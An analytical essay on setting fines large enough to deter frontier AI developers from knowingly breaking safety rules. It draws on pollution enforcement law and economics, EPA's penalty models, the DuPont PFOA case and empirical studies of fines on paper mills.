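# Designing AI safety enforcement for firms willing to absorb penalties

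## Why a company may choose to break a rule and pay

Governments enforce most safety and environmental rules on companies through fines. A regulator or court that finds a violation sets a fine to deter further ones. But if breaking a rule earns more than the fine is likely to cost, a company can break it knowingly and book the fine as an expense, a practice called absorbing the penalty.

The weakness matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have very large sums to spend, they compete to release models quickly, and the laws written for them have so far produced few enforcement cases. Pollution law has produced thousands of cases a year for decades, and economists have measured the effect of many of them on the firms' conduct. Much of the evidence on fining large companies therefore comes from paper mills, power stations and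 chemical plants.

### From a rule to a payment

Enforcement involves a sequence of steps: a rule, monitoring, detection, a decision to prosecute, a sanction, and collection. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, describes how each step works in American pollution law. A plant usually receives a permit that limits what it may release. It does much of the monitoring itself, because pollution is diffuse and hard to trace to its source. Several statutes punish false reports separately. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) detects violations by reading the plants' reports, visiting sites and following up tips from employees and the public.

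EPA can then impose an order or a penalty on its own authority, or refer the case to the Department of Justice, since no statute lets EPA go to court by itself. The department acts on most referrals but maintains that the final decision belongs to the Attorney General. Most cases never reach court. In fiscal year 2024, EPA opened 987 cases seeking administrative penalties, compared with 60 new civil suits. Proving a civil violation is comparatively easy because the government has to show only that the violation more likely than not occurred, and it generally doesn't have to show intent. If the company then refuses to pay, EPA's main recourse is to sue.

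A company avoids a penalty if enforcement fails at any stage, so the chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose the EPA detects half of all violations of some kind, pursues half of those, and wins a penalty in 80 percent of the cases it pursues. The chance that a given violation ends in a penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or one in five.

The main sanctions at the end of the chain are these:

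- An administrative compliance order, in which EPA directs a company to correct a violation, usually by a set date.
- Withdrawal of a permit, which some of the statutes allow.
- An administrative penalty, a fine that EPA imposes itself; most of the legal maximums lie between $20,000 and $70,000 per violation, often for each day it lasts.
- A civil judicial penalty, a daily fine that a court imposes, with a maximum at least as high and without the ceiling on the total that some statutes put on EPA's own fines.
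- An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, backed by fines or imprisonment for contempt; a preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending.
- A consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce in the same way.
- Criminal punishment, which can mean fines, probation or prison, and can reach executives as well as the company.

Many pollution statutes also let private parties sue to enforce the law when the government has not done so. The plaintiffs in these citizen suits must show that the violation injured them in some concrete way.

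Fines often cost companies less than compliance. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* reports that EPA's cases in fiscal year 2011 required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution controls and pay $168 million in fines, or more than $100 on controls for every dollar in fines. That ratio gives some idea of what a company could save by delaying compliance.

### The sum behind the decision

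The standard account of this choice goes back to Bentham in the eighteenth century and took its modern form in a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. As Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, put it, people who break the law need not differ from others in their basic motives; their costs and benefits differ. Someone commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. Becker wrote the expected utility as

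EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. A company that values every dollar equally can drop the U, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, state the resulting rule in its simplest form. Let g be the gain from the violation, f the fine, and p the probability that the authorities detect the violation and impose the fine. The violation pays if

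g > pf

and the company complies if the expected penalty pf is at least as large as g. One of their illustrations is a firm that can either dump a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. Put numbers on it. Hauling costs $100,000, so g is $100,000. The fine for dumping is $300,000 and the chance of paying it is one in four. The expected penalty is $75,000, and the firm comes out $25,000 ahead, on average, by dumping. Raising the fine to $400,000 would remove the advantage. So would leaving the fine alone and raising the chance of paying it to one in three.

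This version assumes that a fine f, imposed with probability p, is paid immediately, but real fines come late. If a company pays after T years and could earn a yearly return r on the money in the meantime, the present value of the expected penalty falls to pf/(1 + r)^T. A violator therefore gains something from long litigation even if it eventually loses.

Managers have to estimate p, and they revise their estimate when they see the regulator act. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review prepared for EPA, separates two effects of a sanction on this basis. Specific deterrence is the effect on the punished firm's later conduct. General deterrence is the effect on other firms, which learn from the case how strict the regulator is. A study of only the punished plant can therefore miss most of a fine's effect.

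The cost-benefit model of compliance is a simplification, as its users know. Alm and Shimshack (2014) concluded in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* that inspections and sanctions deter violations, but that deterrence cannot explain all of firms' behaviour, since many comply more than the model predicts. The model is still the right starting point for a company that is already considering paying penalties instead of complying.

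### Why wealth alone does not defeat a fine

In the model, a firm's wealth does not affect whether it gains by breaking a rule, because wealth does not appear in the condition g > pf, which compares the gain from a violation with the expected penalty. If dumping saves $100,000 and carries an expected penalty of $120,000, a company loses $20,000 on average by dumping, whether it is small or has $100 billion in the bank. The common claim that a company can be too rich for fines to matter is therefore wrong in the model, or at least incomplete.

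Polinsky and Shavell find that the law under-deters firms that cannot pay a large enough fine. To make a violator face the full harm it causes, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance of being fined. If dumped waste does $150,000 of damage and the chance of a fine is one in four, the right fine is $600,000. A rich firm can pay that, but a firm worth $300,000 cannot.

Wealth does have some effect on how companies respond to fines. A fine that could bankrupt a small company deters its owners more than the expected loss would suggest, because they are averse to risk, while a very large company can weigh the same fine by its expected cost alone. There is also some evidence that size affects which enforcement measures work. Shimshack reports that among 116 pulp and paper mills studied by Gray and Shadbegian, plants with larger parent companies responded less to inspections than other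 plants did, but more to enforcement actions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that big companies ignore penalties altogether.

### When paying is the better bargain

If wealth does not explain the choice, one of the terms in the inequality must. Either the fine f is too small, the gain g is unusually large, or the company expects the probability p to be low and payment to be slow.

Most legal maximum fines are fixed by statute at the same amount for a family-owned plating shop and a multinational, while the gain from a violation tends to grow with the business. At a maximum of $70,000 a day, a year-long violation costs $25.6 million, which would close the plating shop. A large plant that earns an extra $1 million a day by operating out of compliance would pay the maximum every day and keep $930,000. Hiring more inspectors cannot fix this, because a maximum fine below the gain leaves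 the violation profitable even when the company is certain to pay. Regulators can sometimes raise the total by charging several violations at once, but breaking the rules remains profitable if the total is still below the gain. The complaint that maximum fines are too small for rich companies is therefore sound when the fines are small relative to what those companies stand to gain, not just relative to their resources.

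A race between companies raises g, the gain from breaking the rule. In an ordinary industry, g is roughly the cost of the equipment or staff that the company did without. In a race, it also includes the value of the time saved. Suppose a safety test delays a product by two months. If each month of delay costs the company $5 million in lost sales, skipping the test gains it $10 million, and with an even chance of being caught, a $20 million fine is enough to offset that gain. If each month is worth $200 million, because the first firm to market takes the customers and the investment, the fine has to be $800 million, even if the company is no richer than in the first case. The dispute over the gas turbines that power data centres for xAI, an AI developer, raises the question of whether a penalty can outweigh the value of saving time.

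In a race, the gain from breaking a rule, g, also depends on what competitors do. A company that obeys a rule can lose the lead if its rivals ignore the rule, but it loses little ground if they obey it too. A regulator that enforces evenly therefore lowers g for every firm at once, and one that lets a single leader off raises g for the rest.

The remaining reason is that the company expects to pay late or not at all. Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, is a clear example of delay. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, the Irish privacy regulator's running list of its penalties, came to just over €4 billion in April 2026, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million, or half of one percent. Under Irish law, a fine is payable only once a court has confirmed it, and an appeal suspends collection. The largest fine anyone had paid was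 Meta's, at €17 million. Every larger one was under appeal, including a €225 million fine on WhatsApp from August 2021. A company that earns 10 percent a year on its capital would value a €225 million fine paid five years late, without interest, at about €140 million. The companies may still lose their appeals and pay in full, and the regulator imposed corrective measures alongside the fines, but the €4 billion total overstates what the fines have cost so far.

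Leniency is harder to measure, and current accounts of it in the United States conflict. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group that presses for stricter enforcement, reported in *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term* that the Justice Department filed 16 civil suits for EPA that year, 76 percent fewer than in President Biden's first. It also found almost 700 plants that EPA lists with "high priority" air violations going back nearly three years, only 12 percent of which had faced any enforcement action in the past year. EPA reported that it concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* relayed the agency's figures of 8,300 inspections and more than $1.2 billion in penalties, restitution and other court-ordered relief.

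Both sets of numbers can be right, because they count different things. A concluded case may be a small administrative settlement, and the Environmental Integrity Project traced nearly 40 percent of the administrative settlements to two provisions, on industrial risk-management plans and drinking-water systems. EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data, found that 71 percent of the cases EPA both began and settled in the administration's first year carried no penalty. A large company weighing a serious violation cares much more about the chance of a lawsuit with a large sum at stake than about the total number of cases, and that chance appears to have dropped sharply.

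A company with political protection can expect lenient enforcement. Enforcement policy varies widely between administrations, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the current EPA requires advance approval for enforcement actions that might affect energy production. A firm that believes its industry is favoured in this way will assign a low value to p, whatever the statute provides. *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014) describes environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance". Citizen suits partly guard against political leniency because plaintiffs can sue without the Attorney General's consent.

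### What pollution law can and cannot teach about AI

Pollution law is a good source of evidence because its enforcement is well documented. EPA publishes a single file covering the inspections, violations and penalties of more than 1.5 million regulated facilities, and many plants regularly report their emissions. Economists can therefore compare a mill's discharges before and after a fine, and with those of mills the regulator took no action against. The worst flaw in the records is that much of the emissions data comes from the polluters. One study in Shimshack's review found that serious hazardous-waste violations fell where states spent more on the environment, while record-keeping violations rose. The fall in serious violations could mean that plants became cleaner or only that they reported less.

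Too few companies train the most capable AI models for researchers to make the statistical comparisons used in pollution studies. The small number of companies also changes how deterrence spreads. When a regulator fines one paper mill, hundreds of others can learn from it. A frontier AI developer has only a few rivals, who will study every detail of the case and may decide that the fine depended on facts specific to that company.

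A second difficulty is that regulators have no instrument for measuring the risk a model adds, as they do for sulphur dioxide in a chimney. They have to rely more on whether the developer ran the required tests, kept its records and reported incidents truthfully, so p depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose.

The possibility of irreversible damage is the biggest weakness in the analogy between pollution and AI. Pollution can be permanent too, and the US Supreme Court has observed that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". But the theory of fines assumes that most harm can be priced. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a firm that would gain $200,000 by causing $150,000 of damage should do so and pay the fine, and society comes out ahead. They even find it optimal to tolerate some violations whose harm exceeds the gain, because catching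 them all costs too much. Neither conclusion holds for a catastrophe. If the harm is large enough, the fine the formula requires, which is the harm divided by the probability of detection, exceeds the wealth of any company, and there may be no one able to collect it afterwards.

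## How large a penalty has to be

A fine F that a company expects to pay with probability p after t years costs it pF/(1 + r)^t in today's money, where r is the yearly return it earns on its capital. The smallest fine that deters a violation makes that cost equal to the gain, G:

F = G(1 + r)^t / p

If a company gains $100 million from a violation and earns 10 percent a year, that gain grows to about $146.4 million in four years. If the company has a one-in-four chance of being fined and would pay after those four years, the fine has to be about $586 million ($146.4 million divided by 0.25) to offset the gain. That is nearly six times the original $100 million.

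The required fine changes a lot with each of the other three terms. If the chance of paying falls to one in eight, the fine has to double to $1.17 billion. If the wait is eight years instead of four, it has to be $857 million. And if the company can earn 25 percent a year on its capital, the fine has to be $977 million even with the four-year wait, because the money it keeps during that time grows faster. A company in a booming industry is therefore harder to deter with a late fine than one in a slow-growing industry, even if both gain the same amount from the violation.

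### Gain or harm

The formula starts from what the company gained, while Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the harm divided by p, starts from the damage the company did. The two amounts can be very different. The EPA Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the agency, gives an example in *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory* (2005). A firm saves $100 by leaving out a safety valve and then spills 10,000 gallons of crude oil into a sensitive coastal area. The board thought $100 was plainly the wrong starting point.

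A fine slightly above $100/p would be enough to make the firm buy the valve, but it leaves no room for error. If the regulator misses part of the saving, such as the labour to install the valve, skipping the valve becomes profitable again. With a fine based on the damage, the regulator could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the firm would still buy the valve. The Science Advisory Board makes the general point that fines based on gain are more likely to end up too low.

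But a fine based on harm doesn't deter violations in the opposite case, where the gain is large and the damage small, because the company can pay for the damage and keep the rest of the gain. That result is acceptable if the law tolerates an activity as long as its benefits exceed its damage. If the law is meant to stop every violation, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by p. The board thought that many of the statutes EPA enforces are meant to stop every violation.

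EPA (2005) had already taken that view when it rejected as "entirely unacceptable" a commenter's proposal to change its penalty method. The proposal would have capped penalties at the social cost of the violation whenever that was lower than the company's gain. A company could then break the law whenever it expected to gain more than the measurable damage, and firms that had paid to comply would look foolish. The agency argued that the time to weigh social costs is when it writes the rule.

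That argument carries over well to rules that require a safety test or an incident report. Skipping a test usually does no harm, but very occasionally it might do an enormous amount. For accidents of this sort the board recommended using expected harm, since neither the company nor the regulator knows in advance how bad a given spill will be. There have been enough oil spills to attempt an estimate, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI models, so the company's gain is a more workable base for the penalty. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for punishing organisations convicted of federal crimes, uses the larger of gain and harm, and lets the court rely on one if the other is too hard to estimate. That approach seems sensible for AI safety rules too.

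### How EPA arrives at a figure

EPA's method for setting penalties dates from 1984. Staff first add the economic benefit, which is what the company gained by not complying, to a gravity component, which reflects how serious the violation was. They then adjust this "preliminary deterrence figure" up or down.

They usually calculate the economic benefit with a computer model called BEN. It distinguishes costs the company delayed, typically equipment it eventually bought, from costs it avoided for good, typically the labour, energy and maintenance needed to run that equipment. The user enters the costs and the dates when the violation began, when it ended, and when the company will pay. BEN compares the cash the company would have spent by complying on time with the cash it actually spent, discounts both to the start of the violation, and compounds the difference forward to the payment date.

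Suppose a plant installs a $10 million scrubber three years late, and the scrubber costs $500,000 a year to run. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a $10 million purchase three years away costs $7.9 million today, so the delay is worth $2.1 million. The avoided running costs are worth another $1.3 million. If the company pays its penalty two years after installing the scrubber, BEN compounds the $3.4 million total over five years, to about $4.9 million. The real model also adjusts for inflation and tax. A company can deduct most compliance costs from its taxable income but almost never a civil penalty, so a dollar of avoided spending saves the company less than a dollar of fines costs it.

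The gravity component is rougher. Staff rank the violation by its actual or possible harm, its importance to the regulatory scheme, and whether the regulator could have got the missing data elsewhere, and then assign a dollar amount. Possible harm covers the quantity and toxicity of the pollutant, the sensitivity of the place, and the length of the violation. It also covers the size of the violator, although size has no bearing on the damage. EPA says the gravity component is meant to leave the violator worse off than companies that obeyed; without it, a violator that was caught would only break even.

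The later adjustments depend on how wilful the violation was, whether the company cooperated, its record, its ability to pay, and anything unusual about the case, including the strength of the government's evidence. EPA has a second model, ABEL, which evaluates whether a corporation or partnership can afford compliance costs, cleanup costs or penalties, according to the agency's page *Penalty and Financial Models*. This protects struggling firms but is of little use to a rich one.

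The method's one large gap, compared with the minimum-fine formula, is that it doesn't divide by p. BEN's compounding does account for the delay, so EPA recovers something close to G(1 + r)^t. In the $100 million example, the economic benefit would be $146 million, and the gravity component would have to supply the remaining $439 million, three times as much. Staff can raise the gravity component for some reasons related to detection, such as when a missing report was the regulator's only source of data or when a particular kind of violation has become widespread. But the Science Advisory Board found that the method had no explicit place for the probability of punishment, and recommended adding one.

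The board thought rough estimates for a few broad types of violation would be enough. It cited a study by Nash of four kinds of fraud and unfair dealing policed by the Federal Trade Commission, which implied that penalties should be about four times the harm. For oil spills above 10,000 gallons, Cohen had estimated a 60 percent chance that the authorities both notice the spill and identify its source, which implies a multiple of 1.7. One commenter doubted that EPA had the legal authority to do any of this. The board replied that deterrence had long been a stated aim of the policy. The current version of BEN still uses only costs and dates as inputs.

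The statutory maximum limits the penalty, whatever amount the method produces. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Yes, Inflation Affects Everything* lists the 2025 maximums, which run up to $124,426 per violation under the Clean Air Act, an amount a court can impose for each day. The maximums normally rise with inflation every January, but a government shutdown prevented the collection of price data for October 2025, and the White House budget office told agencies in OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts. The maximum penalty for one violation that lasts a year is therefore $45.4 million. To reach $586 million, the government would have to prove thirteen separate year-long violations and persuade a judge to impose the maximum for every day of each.

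### Profit from being first

BEN assumes that the company would have sold just as much if it had obeyed the law, so breaking the law changed only its costs. That assumption is reasonable for scrubbers but a poor fit for data centres. When a violation also brings in sales, EPA calls the extra profit "illegal competitive advantage". EPA's example is a dealer selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market. The dealer has saved nothing on pollution controls, because no amount of spending would have made the sales legal.

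In the 1990s, EPA asked the public whether it could build a second model for such cases. Nearly everyone who answered said no because the cases differ too much, and the agency agreed. In 2005, it said it would keep seeking these profits case by case. A few weeks later, the Science Advisory Board advised that the label was unhelpful and proposed asking instead only how much the violation raised the company's profits.

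That can give a smaller number than BEN's. Suppose complying adds $10 to the cost of each unit, and a plant makes 200 units while ignoring the rule. BEN calculates a saving of $2,000. If the plant had complied, though, it would have made only 180 units, because the last 20 would have lost money. If the cost of each additional unit rises steadily with output, the plant's true gain is $1,900. The board concluded that in competitive and monopoly markets saved costs usually overstate the gain, though only slightly if output hardly changes.

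Saved costs can fall far short of what the company gained in two situations. The first is when the company made sales that it could not have made legally at any price, as with the DDT. A company that starts operating before it has government approval is in the same position until the approval is granted. The second is when an industry has only a few firms. In the Cournot model, a standard model of such markets, each firm sets its output assuming that its rivals will not change theirs. If a violator's lower costs let it expand, its rivals cut back, and it gains more than it saved. But other models of such markets give the opposite result, and the board warned that a penalty based on any of these models would be hard to defend in court.

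Frontier AI has few competitors and rewards speed, so both situations could apply. A developer might, for example, switch on the generators at a new data centre without waiting six months for the required permit. If it fitted $20 million of pollution controls six months late, the delay would be worth about $0.9 million at 10 percent a year, and it would avoid perhaps $1 million in running costs. BEN would estimate its benefit at roughly $2 million.

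Now assume that the data centre earns $50 million a month above its operating costs. How much the developer gained depends on what it would otherwise have done:

- If its chips will be obsolete by a fixed date whenever it switches them on, the violation bought six extra months of use, worth about $300 million.
- If the chips would have given it four years of service from any starting date, it receives the same profits half a year sooner, which is worth about $92 million.
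- If it could have rented the same capacity elsewhere for $10 million a month more than its own costs, it gained at most $60 million, whatever the data centre earns.

If a firm has a one-in-four chance of paying a fine after four years, and earns 10 percent a year in the meantime, the minimum fines are $1.76 billion, $542 million and $351 million. The same calculation starting from BEN's $2 million gives $12 million. Under the Clean Air Act, the government could obtain even the $351 million only if it proved sixteen violations, each lasting the whole six months.

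These sums leave out the gain that developers probably care about most, a lasting lead over their rivals. The board thought that if a company starts six months early in a market that takes a year to fill, a regulator could reasonably count the extra sales until the company would have filled the market anyway. But it thought claims that a head start had permanently changed market shares would be "too speculative to withstand scrutiny". A developer might therefore break a rule to win a permanent lead, and no court would count the gain that motivated it.

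The board partly answered this by distinguishing expected gain from actual gain. In its example, a company illegally builds on a wetland because it expects to make money, but the business fails and the actual profit is zero. The board suggested that EPA could find the expected gain in the business plan that executives gave the company's directors, but its members couldn't agree on a general rule for when to do so. For an AI developer, the natural place to look would be the internal documents arguing for an earlier launch date.

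EPA has not produced a general tool for any of this. After the board reported, EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models* still said that none of its models covered illegal competitive advantage. Training notes from NEWMOA (2022), an association of environmental agencies in the northeastern United States, also say that BEN does not calculate "wrongful profits".

### DuPont's choice in 1984

Outsiders rarely see a company weigh the profit from causing harm against a distant penalty, but lawsuits forced DuPont, the American chemical company, to hand over thousands of internal documents. Shapira and Zingales used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026) to reconstruct a decision DuPont made in May 1984.

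DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. Its toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had eye and nostril defects. It moved its female employees out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it had employees collect tap water from nearby homes and public fountains, and found PFOA in the water.

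The heads of nine DuPont business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. DuPont carried on as before and later more than doubled production.

According to a memo from the meeting, the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to a present value of $18.8 million. Giving up PFOA would have put at risk profits they value at about $1.1 billion. They put the cost to health at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate that counts only six diseases among 70,000 neighbours. The incinerator was therefore clearly the right choice for society.

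Whether it was the right choice for shareholders depended on what DuPont would later have to pay. Shapira and Zingales count the payments up to 2017 and discount them to 1984 at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time. The last column discounts each payment at that rate.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine from the state of West Virginia | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
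| 2005 | Settlement of a class action over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring under that settlement | about $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | EPA settlement for failing to disclose information | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $671 million | $31 million |

DuPont also settled in 2001, for an undisclosed sum, with the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died. The known payments come to more than $1.1 billion, but in 1984 they were worth only about $100 million. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million liability makes sense only if the chance of having to pay is above 19 percent. That is the minimum-fine formula solved for p. (Shapira and Zingales also write that $1 billion paid in 2017 equals $100 million in 1984. At 9.8 percent a single payment that late would be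 worth about $46 million. The larger figure fits the payments as DuPont made them, many of them twelve years earlier.)

They think that managers in 1984 would have put the chance well below 19 percent. Chemical companies were reporting very little. When EPA offered a limited amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont's eventual defeat also depended on four pieces of luck for the other side. Through a family connection, the Tennants hired Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails before they realised that courts could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of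 some 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to disease. If each of these had an even chance, all four together had a 6 percent chance.

This is the weakest part of the argument. A manager in 1984 would have worried about every way DuPont could end up in court, and the chance that at least one of them would happen is higher than the chance of the particular one that did. The 19 percent threshold could also be too high or too low. The $18.8 million seems to be based on the incinerator running forever. If it had stopped in 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA, the threshold would be nearer 15 percent. But DuPont had been releasing the chemical since 1951, and an incinerator would have done nothing about the PFOA already in the ground. If it had prevented only half of the later liability, the threshold would be 38 percent. Including payments after 2017 would lower the threshold slightly, because another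 $1 billion paid in 2023 would have been worth $26 million in 1984.

Evidence that the pollution was profitable in advance does not show that DuPont's managers did the calculation and chose to pollute, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim that they did. They write that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone, and that they cannot tell what chance of punishment the executives had in mind. The memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard at low levels of exposure, though it left out key facts. The chief executive whom Bilott later questioned appeared not to have known the worst of it. A description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue" is some evidence that managers expected a heavy liability, but the article dates the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date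 is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what managers expected in 1984.

The case also differs from typical cases of absorbed fines because most of what DuPont did broke no specific rule. The federal law on toxic chemicals exempted substances already in use in 1976 unless EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held that evidence. Nearly all the money DuPont paid therefore went to private plaintiffs and the health programme they won. Its two fines came to $16.7 million, worth about $2.4 million in 1984. If the fines had been the only threat, DuPont would have saved money by going without the incinerator, even if it had been certain to pay both fines.

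Delay weakened the threat of liability more than anything else did. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every payment had come ten years sooner, the liability would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if managers put the chance of punishment below 7.4 percent. Charging interest from the date of the harm would have a similar effect. If the interest rate equals the company's own rate of return, the (1 + r)^t term cancels out of the formula, and the company gains nothing by delaying payment. American courts can award such interest to plaintiffs, but most states cap the rate, and most courts use simple interest. Over 33 years at 9.8 percent, simple interest multiplies a debt by about four, while compound interest multiplies it by about 22.

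### What stops regulators from raising fines

DuPont had a 6 percent chance of paying a fine after 33 years. Under the formula, that fine would have to be about $6.6 billion to make an $18.8 million incinerator worth buying. Legislators could in principle allow fines that large, but several obstacles would remain.

A company can't pay more than it is worth, and one that sees a large liability coming can make itself poorer by paying dividends. It can also move the liability elsewhere. DuPont spun off its Teflon business as a separate company, Chemours, shortly before it lost the first of the personal lawsuits, although the judge made clear that this would not necessarily protect it. Shapira and Zingales suggest that courts should be able to restrict dividends and share buybacks before deciding who is liable. Insolvency is unlikely to limit ordinary fines against the richest AI developers,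 but it is a real limit for smaller ones.

Courts also resist penalties that look out of proportion to the offence. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court has taken to mean fines grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence, and the court has struck down punitive damages on similar grounds. A fine of $586 million for a $100 million gain is open to that objection because most of it makes up for the times the company would have got away with it. A judge may see this as punishing one violator for the violations of others. The Science Advisory Board foresaw this objection and said that if p is so low that the fine must be several times the gain, the agency should look for ways to raise p. Juries don't apply the formula either. In the DuPont trials, the plaintiffs' only expert on the size of the penalty testified about how much money the company made per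 minute.

Most cases settle for less than the nominal penalty. EPA staff can lower the opening figure if a company cooperates or the evidence is weak. A company that promptly reports and corrects its own violation can avoid the gravity component and pay only the economic benefit. This reduction is justified because p is one for a violation the company reports itself. The ordinary settlement discount has no such justification. If companies expect to settle for 60 percent of the nominal penalty, the $586 million fine has to start at $976 million to have the same effect.

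The most serious objection to larger fines is that they make concealment more valuable. With a $586 million fine and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected penalty is worth $100 million today, so a company could spend up to $50 million on halving that chance and still come out ahead. If the fine doubles, it could spend up to $100 million. If the concealment works, the chance of being caught is lower than the regulator assumed, and the new fine is also too small.

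DuPont's behavior was largely consistent with this reasoning. One of its lawyers held workshops to teach employees what not to write down about PFOA. Executives received numbered copies of a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects and had to return them for shredding. When the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure further, they were told to "do the study after we are sued". An AI developer could respond similarly to the threat of a very large fine, by not running an evaluation that might reveal a dangerous capability. Shapira and Zingales therefore put less faith in bigger penalties than in getting information out of companies sooner, for example by paying whistleblowers.

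## What studies of pollution fines have found

The formula for the smallest deterrent fine assumes a calculating company. Much of the evidence on how real companies behave comes from the monthly wastewater reports that large American plants file. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 jurisdictions. The mills committed 423 violations of their limits on two common pollutants, suspended solids and oxygen-depleting organic waste. Regulators imposed 24 fines for these violations, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds.

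That response was large relative to the expected penalty, which averaged only about $2,700 per violation because there was one fine for every 18 violations.

### How one fine affected a whole state

To separate general from specific deterrence, Shimshack and Ward used two variables for each mill in each month. The first was whether the regulator had fined any mill in the jurisdiction in the past year, and the second was whether it had fined that particular mill. Both were true for a fined mill, but only the first was true for its neighbours. The first variable therefore captures the effect shared by all the mills, and the second captures any extra effect on the fined mill.

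The shared effect reduced the chance of a violation by 64 percent. Adding the extra effect raised the total reduction only to 67 percent, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shimshack and Ward conclude that mills learn about the regulator from each other's fines. By the second year, however, the shared effect had shrunk to a 27 percent reduction.

Shimshack and Ward measured changes over time at the same mills rather than comparing strict states with lenient ones. Regulators tend to fine where violations are common, so comparing states would make fines seem to increase violations. A crude check gave nearly the same result, with statewide violation rates 62 percent lower in the years after a fine than in other years.

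A harder problem is that mills might have responded to fines by lying in their reports. After a fine, mills reported no better compliance when an inspector was absent than when one was present, which is some evidence against this. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cleaned up for the visit and lied at other times without this comparison revealing it.

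Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices without fines, which had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours. An order could deter by warning of a later fine, but with so few fines the warning was weak. Forty-four orders are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the finding may not apply to court orders backed by the threat of contempt.

The study provides less evidence on how large a fine should be. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1 percent larger fine lowered the violation rate by 0.11 percent. But they measure fines by their logarithm, which is zero when there was no fine and about 11 for a fine of $48,000. This measure therefore mostly reflects whether there was a fine at all.

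### Mills that were already complying

Fines also led mills that were already well below their permit limits to cut discharges further. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) covered 251 mills in 28 states, with data running to 2004. On average, the mills discharged 38 percent of the organic waste and 31 percent of the solids that their permits allowed. After another mill in the same state was fined, discharges of organic waste fell by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent. The dirtier mills made the largest cuts, but the cleanest quarter also reduced their discharges.

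One explanation is that discharges vary by accident. The bacteria that treat a mill's wastewater are sensitive to temperature and acidity, and some of the equipment stands outdoors. About half the violations for organic waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half their limit. Such a mill can lower its risk of a fine only by discharging even further below its limit. The other explanation is that the same treatment removes both pollutants, so a mill worried about one limit also reduces the other discharge.

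In these data, the fined mill's discharges fell by roughly 15 percent for organic waste and 29 percent for solids, several times the fall at other mills. Specific deterrence therefore looks stronger here than in the 2005 study, although the total effect on the other mills was larger because there were so many of them.

The later study also tested whether the fall in discharges after fines was a coincidence. Fines often follow a period of high discharges, which might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward measured the fall against each mill's usual level rather than against that high level. When they reassigned the fines to mills at random, the effect almost disappeared.

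### Bigger fines and likelier fines

The best-known test of larger fines is Stafford (2002), *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*. In 1991, EPA raised its penalties for hazardous-waste violations to 10 or 20 times their earlier level, and compliance improved, according to Resources for the Future's *Where Things Stand with Hazardous Waste Regulation*. Stafford compared violations before and after the change but, as Shimshack and Ward point out, had no data on the fines regulators later imposed, so the study measures the effect of the threat of larger fines. Attributing the improvement to that threat also requires ruling out other changes around 1991. The threat probably matters less for accidents, such as leaking storage tanks, because companies do not choose to have them.

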